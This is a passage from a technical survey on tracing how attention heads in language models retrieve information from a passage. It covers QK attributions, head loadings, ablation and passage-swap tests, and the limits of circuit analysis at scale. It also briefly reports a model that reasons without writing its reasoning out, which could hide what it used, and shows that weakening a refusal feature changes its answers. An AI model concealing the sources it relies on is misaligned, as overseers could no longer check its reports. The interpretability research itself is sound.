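| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The RAGTruth figures again combine all three tasks, so part of RAGLens's score may also come from recognizing the task. Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier from the same kind of features, and it scored 0.71 on question answering in RAGTruth but 0.49 on SQuAD. RAGLens selects and combines features differently, so it may transfer better, but a single score per dataset isn't enough to tell.

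A detector can still be useful for choosing which answers to check first, although a high score does not establish whether an answer depended on the context. The detector needs separate validation for each task on data from the system where it will run, and a comparison with a trivial rule such as flagging every answer of one type.

### From evidence to a verdict

Four kinds of evidence help determine whether an answer depends on a passage. In the table's example, the prompt's passage has been edited to put the Space Needle in New York, and the model answers "New York".

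| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention:** a head attends to "New" from the final position | The head's query matches the key at "New" | Whether the head writes anything useful |
| **Write direction:** the head's output raises "New" relative to "Seattle" | The head pushes towards the passage's answer | Whether later components cancel the push, and whether the answer needs it |
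| **Ablation:** removing a group of retrieval heads changes the answer, and removing matched random heads doesn't | The answer relies on these heads | Whether they carry the passage's answer or something else, such as the question |
| **Passage swap:** changing the city in the passage changes the answer to match | The answer depends on the passage | Which components carry the information |

Ablation deserves more weight than attention or write direction because it tests whether a component helps cause the answer. Measures that don't test this can identify a different component. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons, the individual units of an MLP, first by how much information they carried about the answer and then by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

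These combinations justify the following conclusions:

| Attention | Write direction | Ablation | Passage swap | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | A head attended to the passage; no verdict on the answer |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | The passage may have contributed; dependence is unproven |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Dependence is likely if the model still answers normally without a passage |
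| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer depends on the passage, at least partly through these heads |
| Any | Any | No | Yes | The answer depends on the passage; the trace missed a route, or other components compensated |
| Any | Any | Any | No | The answer did not depend on the detail that was changed, with this wording |

Only the passage swap is enough by itself, because it directly tests whether the answer depends on the context. It is also the easiest causal test to run on a single answer, so it makes sense to do it first. The trace is needed to explain how the information reached the answer. Combined with the patching test described earlier, the trace can also show whether the same heads matter when the passage and memory agree.

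If changing a fact in the passage doesn't change the answer, the test should be repeated with different wording. In Pandere and colleagues' experiment, the tuned Llama model followed 26% of the false facts when they were stated tersely and 95% of the same facts when they were presented coherently. On at least 69% of the prompts, a one-sentence edit would suggest that the model ignores its context, while a full rewrite would show that it doesn't. Because the result depends on the replacement text, any conclusion about where the answer came from should state exactly how the passage was changed.

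For example, suppose a model answers "Seattle" when given a passage that correctly places the Space Needle there. Rewriting the whole passage to place it in New York changes the answer to "New York" for nine of ten wordings of the question. On those nine prompts, ablating eight retrieval heads identified using other questions restores "Seattle" seven times, while ablating matched random heads never does. From these hypothetical results, we could conclude that the answer depends on which city the passage names, and that this information travels largely through those eight heads. We would need a separate test to conclude the same about a one-line correction at the end of a long document.

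## Tracing composition in a production model with learned features

Ablating a group of retrieval heads can show that an answer travels through them, but not what information makes them attend to the passage. Researchers at Anthropic studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older production model, by splitting its activations into features and tracing which pairs of features produce a high attention score. In these traces, heads carry information between features.

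### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo it. Its encoder turns the vector x at one position into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of features:

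x = Σ_m a_m f_m + b + e

Here f_m is the direction of feature m, a_m its activation, b a constant bias and e the error, the part the features do not reproduce. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the names are interpretations.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the model's MLPs. They used these features to build attribution graphs, whose nodes are the features active on one prompt, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. Each edge measures how much one node contributed to another. The replacement is imperfect, and in an 18-layer test model it gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers therefore added the error back so that the output matched exactly. The original model might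 still use a different mechanism, so they also checked graphs by changing features and observing the effects.

Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns from a normal run fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done for path expansion, so that contributions would add up along the edges. The resulting graphs capture the OV circuits but leave out the QK circuits.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continued with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but almost nothing from "National". The researchers suspected that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show. A graph of the Space Needle prompt would have a similar gap. It might have a strong edge from "New" in the passage to the logit of "New", but it wouldn't show why the heads attended to that city and not to "St".

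Training SAEs on the outputs of attention layers does not solve this. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Progress on Attention* that it made graphs somewhat easier to read, but those features describe what the layers output after the attention pattern has formed.

### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the patterns by writing the attention score itself in terms of features. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Substituting the sum of features for both x_i and x_j in the score (before division by √d) gives

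x_iᵀ QK x_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_im a_jn (f_mᵀ QK f_n) + bias terms + error terms

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The factor f_mᵀ QK f_n depends only on the weights, while the two activations depend on the prompt, so a term is zero unless the prompt activates both features. The bias terms have b in place of a feature on one side or both. The error terms are all those that contain e_i or e_j. Listing the terms by size gives the QK attribution.

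ACC++ splits the same kind of score by the component that wrote each part, while QK attribution splits it by what each part represents. QK attribution is easier to read but doesn't identify the earlier head.

The largest term is not always the one that matters. Suppose a retrieval head has these scores (after division by √d) on the passage with two landmarks. The numbers and features are invented.

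| Query side | Key side | Score at "New" | Score at "St" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question is about the Space Needle | City of the Space Needle | 4 | 0 |
| About to name a city | City name | 5 | 5 |
| Bias | City name | 1 | 1 |
| Terms with errors | | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **7** |

The largest term explains why the head attends to cities and not to other words. But that term is the same for both cities, so the difference that gives "New" 98% of the attention the two share comes entirely from the first row.

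Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not the competition between them. They can inspect the terms at other positions, including negative terms, but must find the important ones by hand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) raises the same problem for a table of scores between every pair of features at a head, since the scores' ranking across the keys is what matters. The features also leave out the effect of distance between tokens in models that rotate queries and keys.

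### Head loadings and the number of paths

A QK attribution explains a particular head's attention, but a graph with frozen attention doesn't show which heads carried an edge. Those heads are hard to identify with transcoder features because the number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Suppose two features are five layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer. At each layer, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, so there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, not counting the different token positions they could pass through.

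Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. No edge can then contain a chain of heads. A chain appears as a series of edges, with features between them that a researcher can read. An edge can still run through several heads in the same layer, and each one's share is its head loading:

loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ OV_h v_s) A^h_ts

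Here, s is the source feature and t is the target feature. Their activations are a_s and a_t, and their directions are v_s and v_t. OV_h is head h's OV matrix, and A^h_ts is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. LOCOS uses nearly the same product to score retrieval heads, but with the answer's logit as the target.

The rest of the edge comes from the MLP and from the residual stream carrying the feature forward. The drawback of this design is that an MLP now lies between the features and is no longer linear, so its part of the edge may hold only for that exact prompt.

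Together, the two formulas give a procedure for tracing composition:

1. Follow the strongest edges back from the answer's logit to a feature at an earlier position.
2. Use the head loadings to find the heads that carried those edges.
3. Run a QK attribution on these heads for that pair of positions.
4. Find the edges that lead into the top key-side feature. If they come from another position, their head loadings name the earlier heads, and the connection is K-composition. Edges into the query-side feature reveal Q-composition in the same way.
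5. Weaken the feature only where those heads read it, and check both their attention and the answer.

### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

Kamath and colleagues first applied the method to a case of induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which showed only that the model had copied the name. The new graph showed two stages:

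| | Earlier heads | Later heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attend from | The first "Sally" | The second "Aunt" |
| Attend to | The first "Aunt" | The first "Sally" |
| Matching features | "First name" with "title preceding name" | Features that match any name, and others that match the name of an aunt or uncle |
| What they write | "The last token was Aunt", "name of an aunt or uncle" | "Say Sally" |

This is K-composition, since the earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name and the later heads attend to it partly because of that mark. The pattern is the same as in the two-layer models, but the matching is different. Here, the earlier heads' scores depend mostly on a first name following a title, and the "title" features also respond to words such as "Mr." The researchers did not analyze the effect of position, which probably matters too. For example, if the text mentioned several aunts, the heads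 should link each name to the nearest title.

To test the second stage, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence for the second stage, because the heads' values and the rest of the residual stream at "Sally" stayed the same. The experiment does not test the first stage, in which earlier heads write the mark. That claim rests on attributions, and patching those heads would be the natural check.

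The researchers had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect they needed this many because of self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when the steered ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. They still had to change several heads together, which suggests that the task is spread across heads even without self-repair. Jermyn and colleagues had found signs of this in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for one attention layer, and when each feature could use only a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate.

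Changing a model can concentrate its computation in fewer heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs. But a trace of the retrained model does not explain the original.

An example with a longer name showed that one head can match several properties at once. When the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features match "token after Mary" features, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features match each other. The two kinds interacted little, so removing one match would lower the attention score but not necessarily change where the head attends.

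### When memory decides what to copy

In a second case, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). It answered "B", and the older graph again showed only that it had copied the letter.

QK attributions showed that the heads responsible match a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of the attention score came from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. Another part came from query features that signal that a multiple-choice answer is due. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed. They could not fully trace how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because large error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

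The answer in this case depended on both the prompt and parametric memory. The letter "B" came from the prompt, so exchanging the labels should change it. But the knowledge that selected option B came from memory, because no text in the prompt said when the war ended. A retrieval head could work the same way. If a passage says that one source puts the Space Needle in Seattle and another puts it in New York, memory could mark "Seattle" as correct, and the head would then copy it from the passage. The head's attention and write direction would both look the same as in ordinary reading from context. This might explain why GPT-2 XL nearly always copied the true statement when Jin and colleagues gave it a true one and a false one, though their experiments did not test this explanation.

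Kamath and colleagues also found heads that compare a statement with facts the model has learned. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. The relevant edges start from similar features at "banana" in both cases, but different heads carry them. One set of heads attends strongly when the color matches the fruit, and another when it doesn't. Lowering a "yellow" feature and raising a "red" one in these heads' queries changed "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Heads like these could help a model detect that a passage contradicts what it learned in training, but the study used only one-line questions without passages.

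### What heads do on ordinary text

A trace of one prompt shows only what a head does on that prompt. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a head's strongest examples across a large body of ordinary text and runs QK attributions on any pair of tokens. It also runs OV attributions, which split a head's output into pairs of features, one the head reads and one it writes. They used the tool on four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

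One fuzzy induction head links rhyming lines of poetry. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". The main query-side feature responds to the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output is still a literal copy, because it reads "the current token is a line break" and writes "say a line break". Other heads match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". These heads were mostly in the middle layers, while early induction heads tended to match exact tokens. The usual induction score finds only exact matches, so it would miss a head that connects "Where is the tower?" with a passage that says "located".

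One early head does three unrelated jobs. It helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one, and it also joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job. To measure line width, it relies on heads in the previous layer that together count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that five heads in the first layer jointly predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and that eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

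Ablating this head would remove all three functions at once. A few examples can also be misleading about a single function. The attributions suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

**Answer selection.** The head behind the multiple-choice answers has a broader role. Its strongest examples included sentiment labels and dialogues, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head matched a query from a position where the model was about to repeat relevant content with content the model had already marked as relevant, then copied that content. The features for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behavior,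 although they checked only a handful of examples and have no precise description to test. Of the four heads, this one is the most like a retrieval head, but it depends on earlier components to mark the content as relevant.

The last head attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. The researchers generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights create this preference. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key projections, that similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is about zero.

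### The attended token may not show what the head reads

One example of the mismatch head's attention was puzzling at first. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The QK attribution paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature in the key. The word "a" doesn't itself refer to Zambia, so an earlier component must have put the feature there.

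Luger and colleagues then ranked all heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word related to Zambia. They found a head that attends there and writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head reads, which shows K-composition in a production model on text that wasn't written as a test.

They tested the later head by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places:

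| Place named | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The two Zambian names almost eliminated the attention, which fits the idea that the head avoids places that belong together. But most other countries also got far less than 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast matters besides its not being Zambia. These swaps change only the query, so confirming the composition would require removing what the earlier head wrote at "a" and checking whether the later head's attention falls.

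In retrieved text, the attended token may not show what information the head is reading, so a tool that highlights the most attended words can point to the wrong evidence. When the prompt contains several passages, the fact may even come from a different passage, since a token in the third can carry information copied from the first. Deleting the attended sentence might then leave the fact available elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to list the features at the attended position and trace the edges that lead into them before naming the source of an answer.

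### Binding features without a trained dictionary

Anthropic's method needs SAEs for every layer, and many people who want to trace a model don't have them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found features in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B using only suitable prompts.

The main test concerned binding, the link between things that belong together. A prompt states which object is in which box, for example that the jam is in box Z, and then asks where the jam is. A head could find the right box by the object's identity (jam) or by its order (the second object goes with the second box). The same two methods are possible with two landmarks and two cities.

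To isolate one feature, Lee and colleagues collect a head's query q at the final token and its keys k at the box labels. They average the matrix q kᵀ over pairs that match on the feature and over pairs that don't, then subtract:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ (matching) − average of q kᵀ (not matching)

Suppose one coordinate of the query is +1 when the question concerns the first object and −1 when it concerns the second, and the key has the same coordinate for the boxes. The product is +1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others, so the difference is 2. Anything the prompts hold constant between the two groups cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the feature's directions in the query and in the key. The number of singular values needed to cover 99% of ΔC's squared norm estimates how many dimensions the feature has.

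For order, the researchers compared the box in the same place as the object with the other boxes. For identity, they made copies of each prompt with a different object, such as a pen, in the same box. They used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each and found nine heads in Llama that picked the right box at least 30% of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten.

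They then swapped these parts of the keys between the correct box and a random one. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The heads therefore use both features, but they also use other information.

A feature with a large singular value may not affect attention. The trace of q kᵀ is the dot product of q and k, so the trace of ΔC is the average gap in score (before division by √d) between matching and non-matching pairs. Each pair of directions contributes σ (u · v) to that gap, where σ is its singular value, u the query direction and v the key direction. If u and v are perpendicular, queries and keys vary together along them without changing the average gap. Lee and colleagues found that queries and keys aligned in their binding features, and the swaps confirm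 that these features matter.

The method can also split a single attention score. Lee and colleagues divide the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, then take the dot product of each part with the key. In one example, identity contributed more to the scores than order did, and some of the order signal went to a wrong box. Where the order and identity features overlap, the calculation assigns the shared part to whichever feature it removes first.

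This split could show whether a head finds "New" in the Space Needle passage because it belongs to the Space Needle or because it is the first city. A head that relies mainly on order may fail when the retriever returns the same facts in a more complicated arrangement.

This method requires choosing the feature in advance. An SAE can reveal features that nobody would have built a contrast to look for, such as a Zambian feature on the word "a". The method also failed in small test models when a head had too few dimensions to keep two features apart, and Lee and colleagues don't know how often this happens in large models.

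### Long retrieved documents

None of these studies systematically tested long retrieved documents. Kamath and colleagues used prompts of a few lines, and the longest lists in Lee and colleagues' binding test had nine pairs. The HeadVis examples come from ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues list long contexts as future work because researchers have rarely studied heads that attend over long distances.

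People outside Anthropic can now run some of these tests. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Running QK attributions on a new prompt with Anthropic's *headvis* code still requires a trained dictionary of features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a ready-made alternative for Qwen3-1.7B. This tool draws attribution graphs with separate nodes for attention and lists the feature pairs behind each attention node.

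Longer passages make the analysis harder. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly a hundred active features per token. At that rate, one head has about 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of query and key tokens, or about 30 million for a single query token over a 3,000-token passage.

A long prompt also adds competing keys, which a QK attribution for one position doesn't show. If the retrieved documents contained 300 other city names, each scoring the same as "St" in the invented table above, "New" would get only 15% of the attention that the cities share, instead of 98%, but its QK attribution would be the same. A trace of a long prompt therefore has to include the strongest competing keys. A useful first experiment would be to add other cities a few at a time and check whether the features that favor "New" still decide the answer.

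## Where toy-model circuit analysis stops holding

Elhage and colleagues designed composition scores and path expansion for models with two layers, no MLPs, plain softmax attention and short inputs. None of these conditions holds in a production model. The same code still returns a score for every pair of heads, so its output doesn't show that the analysis is no longer valid.

### MLPs between the heads

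MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights. In the standard design, a layer's four attention matrices have 4d² weights, where d is the width of the residual stream. An MLP with a hidden layer four times as wide has 8d², or two-thirds of the layer's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B the share is 81%, because each MLP has three matrices instead of two and the attention heads share some weights.

An MLP can pass a signal from one head to another in a form that composition scores don't register. Say that an earlier head writes the direction a, "about the Space Needle", at the position of "New", and that the token itself supplies the direction b, "city name". One neuron computes

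n = max(0, a·x + b·x − 1)

and writes n times a third direction, c, which means "the Space Needle's city". The retrieval head's key matrix reads only c. With a, b and c at right angles and of length 1, the K score between the two heads is exactly 0. But removing the earlier head lowers n from 1 to 0, so the retrieval head's attention to "New" depends entirely on it.

Multiplying the MLP's weights into the score doesn't solve the problem, because doing so treats every neuron as active on every prompt. This neuron is inactive at "St", where b is present but a is missing.

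Path patching can show how much of one attention head's effect on another passes through MLPs. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute when they patched a connection. Repeating the patch with the MLPs held at their original outputs leaves only the direct path between the heads, so the difference between the two results is the effect that passes through the MLPs. If the difference is large, the composition score for that pair is not informative.

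The next step is to find out what the MLP did, which may be easier than researchers once thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

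That would make it practical to trace a route from a head to a neuron to another head. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so a trace that tests neurons one at a time could find only weak effects even when the route is important.

### The number of paths

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads that could compose. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 such pairs (496 pairs of layers times 1,024 pairs of heads for each) and about 163 million chains of three heads. Llama-3.1-8B has about 80 billion routes from one head through one MLP neuron to another head. These counts don't include token positions.

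With this many candidates, some will look important by chance. If a test wrongly flags 5% of unconnected pairs, it could produce about 25,000 false connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper notes that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

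A useful control is to run the same search on a randomly initialized copy of the model. The copy can't answer the question, but we can still measure whether patching an earlier head changes a later head's attention. If the search finds connections as strong as those in the trained model, its threshold is too low.

Most researchers avoid the full search by working backwards from the answer. A head in the last of 32 layers has 992 possible senders. Testing these, keeping the best five and then testing the senders of each takes fewer than 6,000 tests per branch. However, this search may find only connections that are strong individually. If 100 earlier heads each add 0.03 to a retrieval head's score for "New", together they add 3, but a threshold of 0.1 would discard them all. This concern is realistic because Kamath and colleagues had to steer many heads together to change one answer. Patching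 the discarded heads as a group would show whether they matter.

### What newer kinds of attention do to QK and OV

By the end of 2025, widely used open-weight models had changed nearly every part of the attention calculation. All the models in this table use rotary positions in at least some layers.

| Model | Keys and values | Rescales queries and keys | What its layers can read |
|---|---|---|---|
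| Llama-3.1-8B | Shared by groups of 4 heads | No | All earlier tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | Shared by groups of 4 heads | Yes | All earlier tokens |
| Gemma 3 27B | Shared by pairs of heads | Yes | In 5 of 6 layers, the last 1,024 tokens |
| gpt-oss-20b | Shared by groups of 8 heads | No | In half the layers, the last 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rebuilt from one compressed vector | Rescales the compressed vectors | 2,048 selected tokens |
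| Qwen3-Next-80B | Shared by groups of 8 heads | Yes | In 3 of 4 layers, only a running memory |

Rotary position embeddings replace the fixed matrix W_Qᵀ W_K with W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K, where the rotation R_Δ depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens, so each distance has its own K-composition score.

The rotation acts on pairs of dimensions, called planes, and each plane turns at its own speed. A query and key that match perfectly in one plane have a score of 1 there at distance 0. If the plane turns 1 radian per token, the score is 0.54 at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. If it turns 0.0001 radians per token, the score is still 0.96 at 3,000 tokens.

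*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) shows that only the slow rotary planes matter beyond a few thousand tokens in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With only 28 of the 64 planes kept in the stored keys, Mistral-7B still found every distant item it had found before. For a long passage, a composition score over all 64 planes therefore includes many matches that don't help a head find the text. It would be better to calculate the score at the actual distance.

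Before a head reads the residual stream, normalization divides the stream by its overall size. The learned weights in this step can be folded into W_Q, W_K and W_V, but the division depends on the prompt. Suppose an early head writes a vector of length 1 and the stream's size grows from 1 to 5 over the next 20 layers. The head's contribution to a later attention score is then a fifth of what it would have been without that growth, but the composition score is the same at any depth because it is computed only from the weights.

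Some models also rescale each query and key after the projection. The attention score then depends only on the directions of the two vectors, up to a learned scale. If one earlier head supplies the whole key, doubling its output has no effect on the score. One can still split the score into contributions by fixing the rescaling factors at their values from the normal run, but the contributions no longer predict the effect of a large change.

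In grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_K and one W_V but have their own queries. Each head still has its own QK and OV products, but patching the shared key changes every head in the group. An effect that seems to belong to one retrieval head in Llama-3.1-8B may therefore come from any of the four heads in its group. Isolating one head requires giving it a separate copy of the key.

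DeepSeek's models go further and compress each token into one short vector, from which every head rebuilds its own keys and values. One can multiply the compression into both the query-key and output-value products, but these omit the rescaling that the model applies to the short vector before rebuilding the keys and values. The query-key product also omits a separate rotary key that all heads share.

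**Sparse and local attention.** DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a small scoring network to choose which tokens each query can attend to. If the network doesn't select "New", no head in that layer can attend to it, even if its key matches the query well. An earlier head could redirect a retrieval head by changing this selection, and this effect would not appear in the retrieval head's QK matrix. In models with local layers, those layers can use a fact from 3,000 tokens back only after a global layer or a series of local heads has moved it closer. V-composition may therefore matter more in these models than it did in the two-layer study.

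**Hybrid layers.** Hybrid models replace many attention layers with recurrent ones, which store earlier text in a matrix S of fixed size. In the simplest version, each token adds v_j k_jᵀ to S, and the layer's output at position i is

S q_i = Σ_j (k_j · q_i) v_j

Linear attention has no softmax, so the matrix products can still be interpreted. But the linear-attention layers in Qwen3-Next also let old content fade and overwrite stored entries whose keys resemble a new token's key. How much information from the token "New" remains therefore depends on every token after it. These layers have no attention maps, but activation patching still works on their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists the transfer of methods beyond transformers as an open problem.

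### Long prompts

A circuit found on short prompts may behave differently on long ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on Python code. Whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two depends on the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. Because this average shrinks as the list grows, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could not have predicted this from a list of important heads alone, because the prediction depended on knowing the algorithm.

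Long prompts also change where most attention goes. Oskin classified the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from novels. About 60% went to sinks. Of the rest, about half went to the current token and its 64 nearest predecessors, and 18% to content words further back. Exact and approximate induction together accounted for only 3.4%. A search limited to induction heads would therefore miss most of what the heads do, although a small share of attention can still have a large effect.

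Distance affects matching by meaning the most. In Oskin's tests, models found a passage from a description 95% of the time at the front of the window, but only 0–16% at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so scale alone did not solve the problem. When the context contained several similar passages, the model read one only if that passage was available when the model processed the question's key word. This suggests that in the Space Needle prompt, "Needle" in the question may matter more to the choice of passage than the final token.

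### Answers that pass through generated reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers. If it writes "The passage says the Space Needle is in New York", a retrieval head at the final position can copy "New" from that sentence. The head then gives the passage almost no attention, so tracing only the last token would make the passage seem to hardly matter.

Changing the passage has the same problem if the reasoning stays as it was. The following numbers are invented:

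| City in the passage | Reasoning | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Original | 0.98 |
| Chicago | Original text kept | 0.95 |
| Chicago | Generated again | 0.03 |

The swap lowers the probability by 0.03 when the reasoning is held fixed and by 0.95 when the model generates its reasoning again. Only the second comparison measures context dependence as a user would understand it. Reasoning varies between runs, so each condition needs several samples.

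To trace the internal route, one can treat the reasoning as a series of earlier answers:

1. Trace the final token to the word it copied in the reasoning.
2. Cut the text just before that word, and trace how the model produced it.
3. Repeat until the trace reaches the passage or ends in parametric memory.

When a head attends to a word in the model's reasoning, the information it reads may not come from the word itself. Earlier heads may have moved information from the passage to that position, as they did at "a" in the Zambia example. Deleting the passage after the model has finished reasoning, then recomputing everything from the remaining text, shows whether the written words are enough.

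Generated text can also help a model find a passage. Oskin reports that a model couldn't find distant text from a description but could once it had named the thing described. In that case, the reasoning affects the retrieval head's query, and the answer may still come straight from the passage.

Reading a model's written reasoning cannot replace these tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like this could use a retrieved passage without mentioning it.

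### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran the first serious test of circuit analysis at large scale. They studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 heads, as it answered multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. Small models couldn't do the task, so studying them could not have revealed the circuit for it.

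The basic tools, measuring direct effects and patching, worked. The researchers calculated each component's direct effect on the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from one prompt into another moved most of the model's preference to the second prompt's answer.

They also found Q-composition. "Correct letter" heads attend from the final position to the label of the right answer and copy it, much as a retrieval head copies "New". Other heads, which the paper calls content gatherers, first attend to the text of the right answer and write information from it to the final position. The correct letter heads then use that information in their queries. The values they read came from a large set of MLPs in the early and middle layers, so scores between pairs of heads would have missed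 the MLPs' contribution.

A component's direct effect did not reliably predict its total effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain why. The most prominent content gatherer had a larger total effect than direct effect, because it acted mainly through the heads that used its output.

The researchers had less success explaining what the heads represent. They could reduce the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions with no loss on MMLU, and these dimensions seemed to encode "the Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed not to contribute at all. The description "Nth item" was accurate on the original prompts but unreliable on others, which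 is a good reason to test a retrieval head with several passage formats.

Later work with learned features has made more progress on this part. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added sentence said that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Features for harm at the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query and reduced attention to the correct option. Weakening that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This explains the change in attention in terms a reader can check, but only for one kind of prompt.

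### Training models to have smaller circuits

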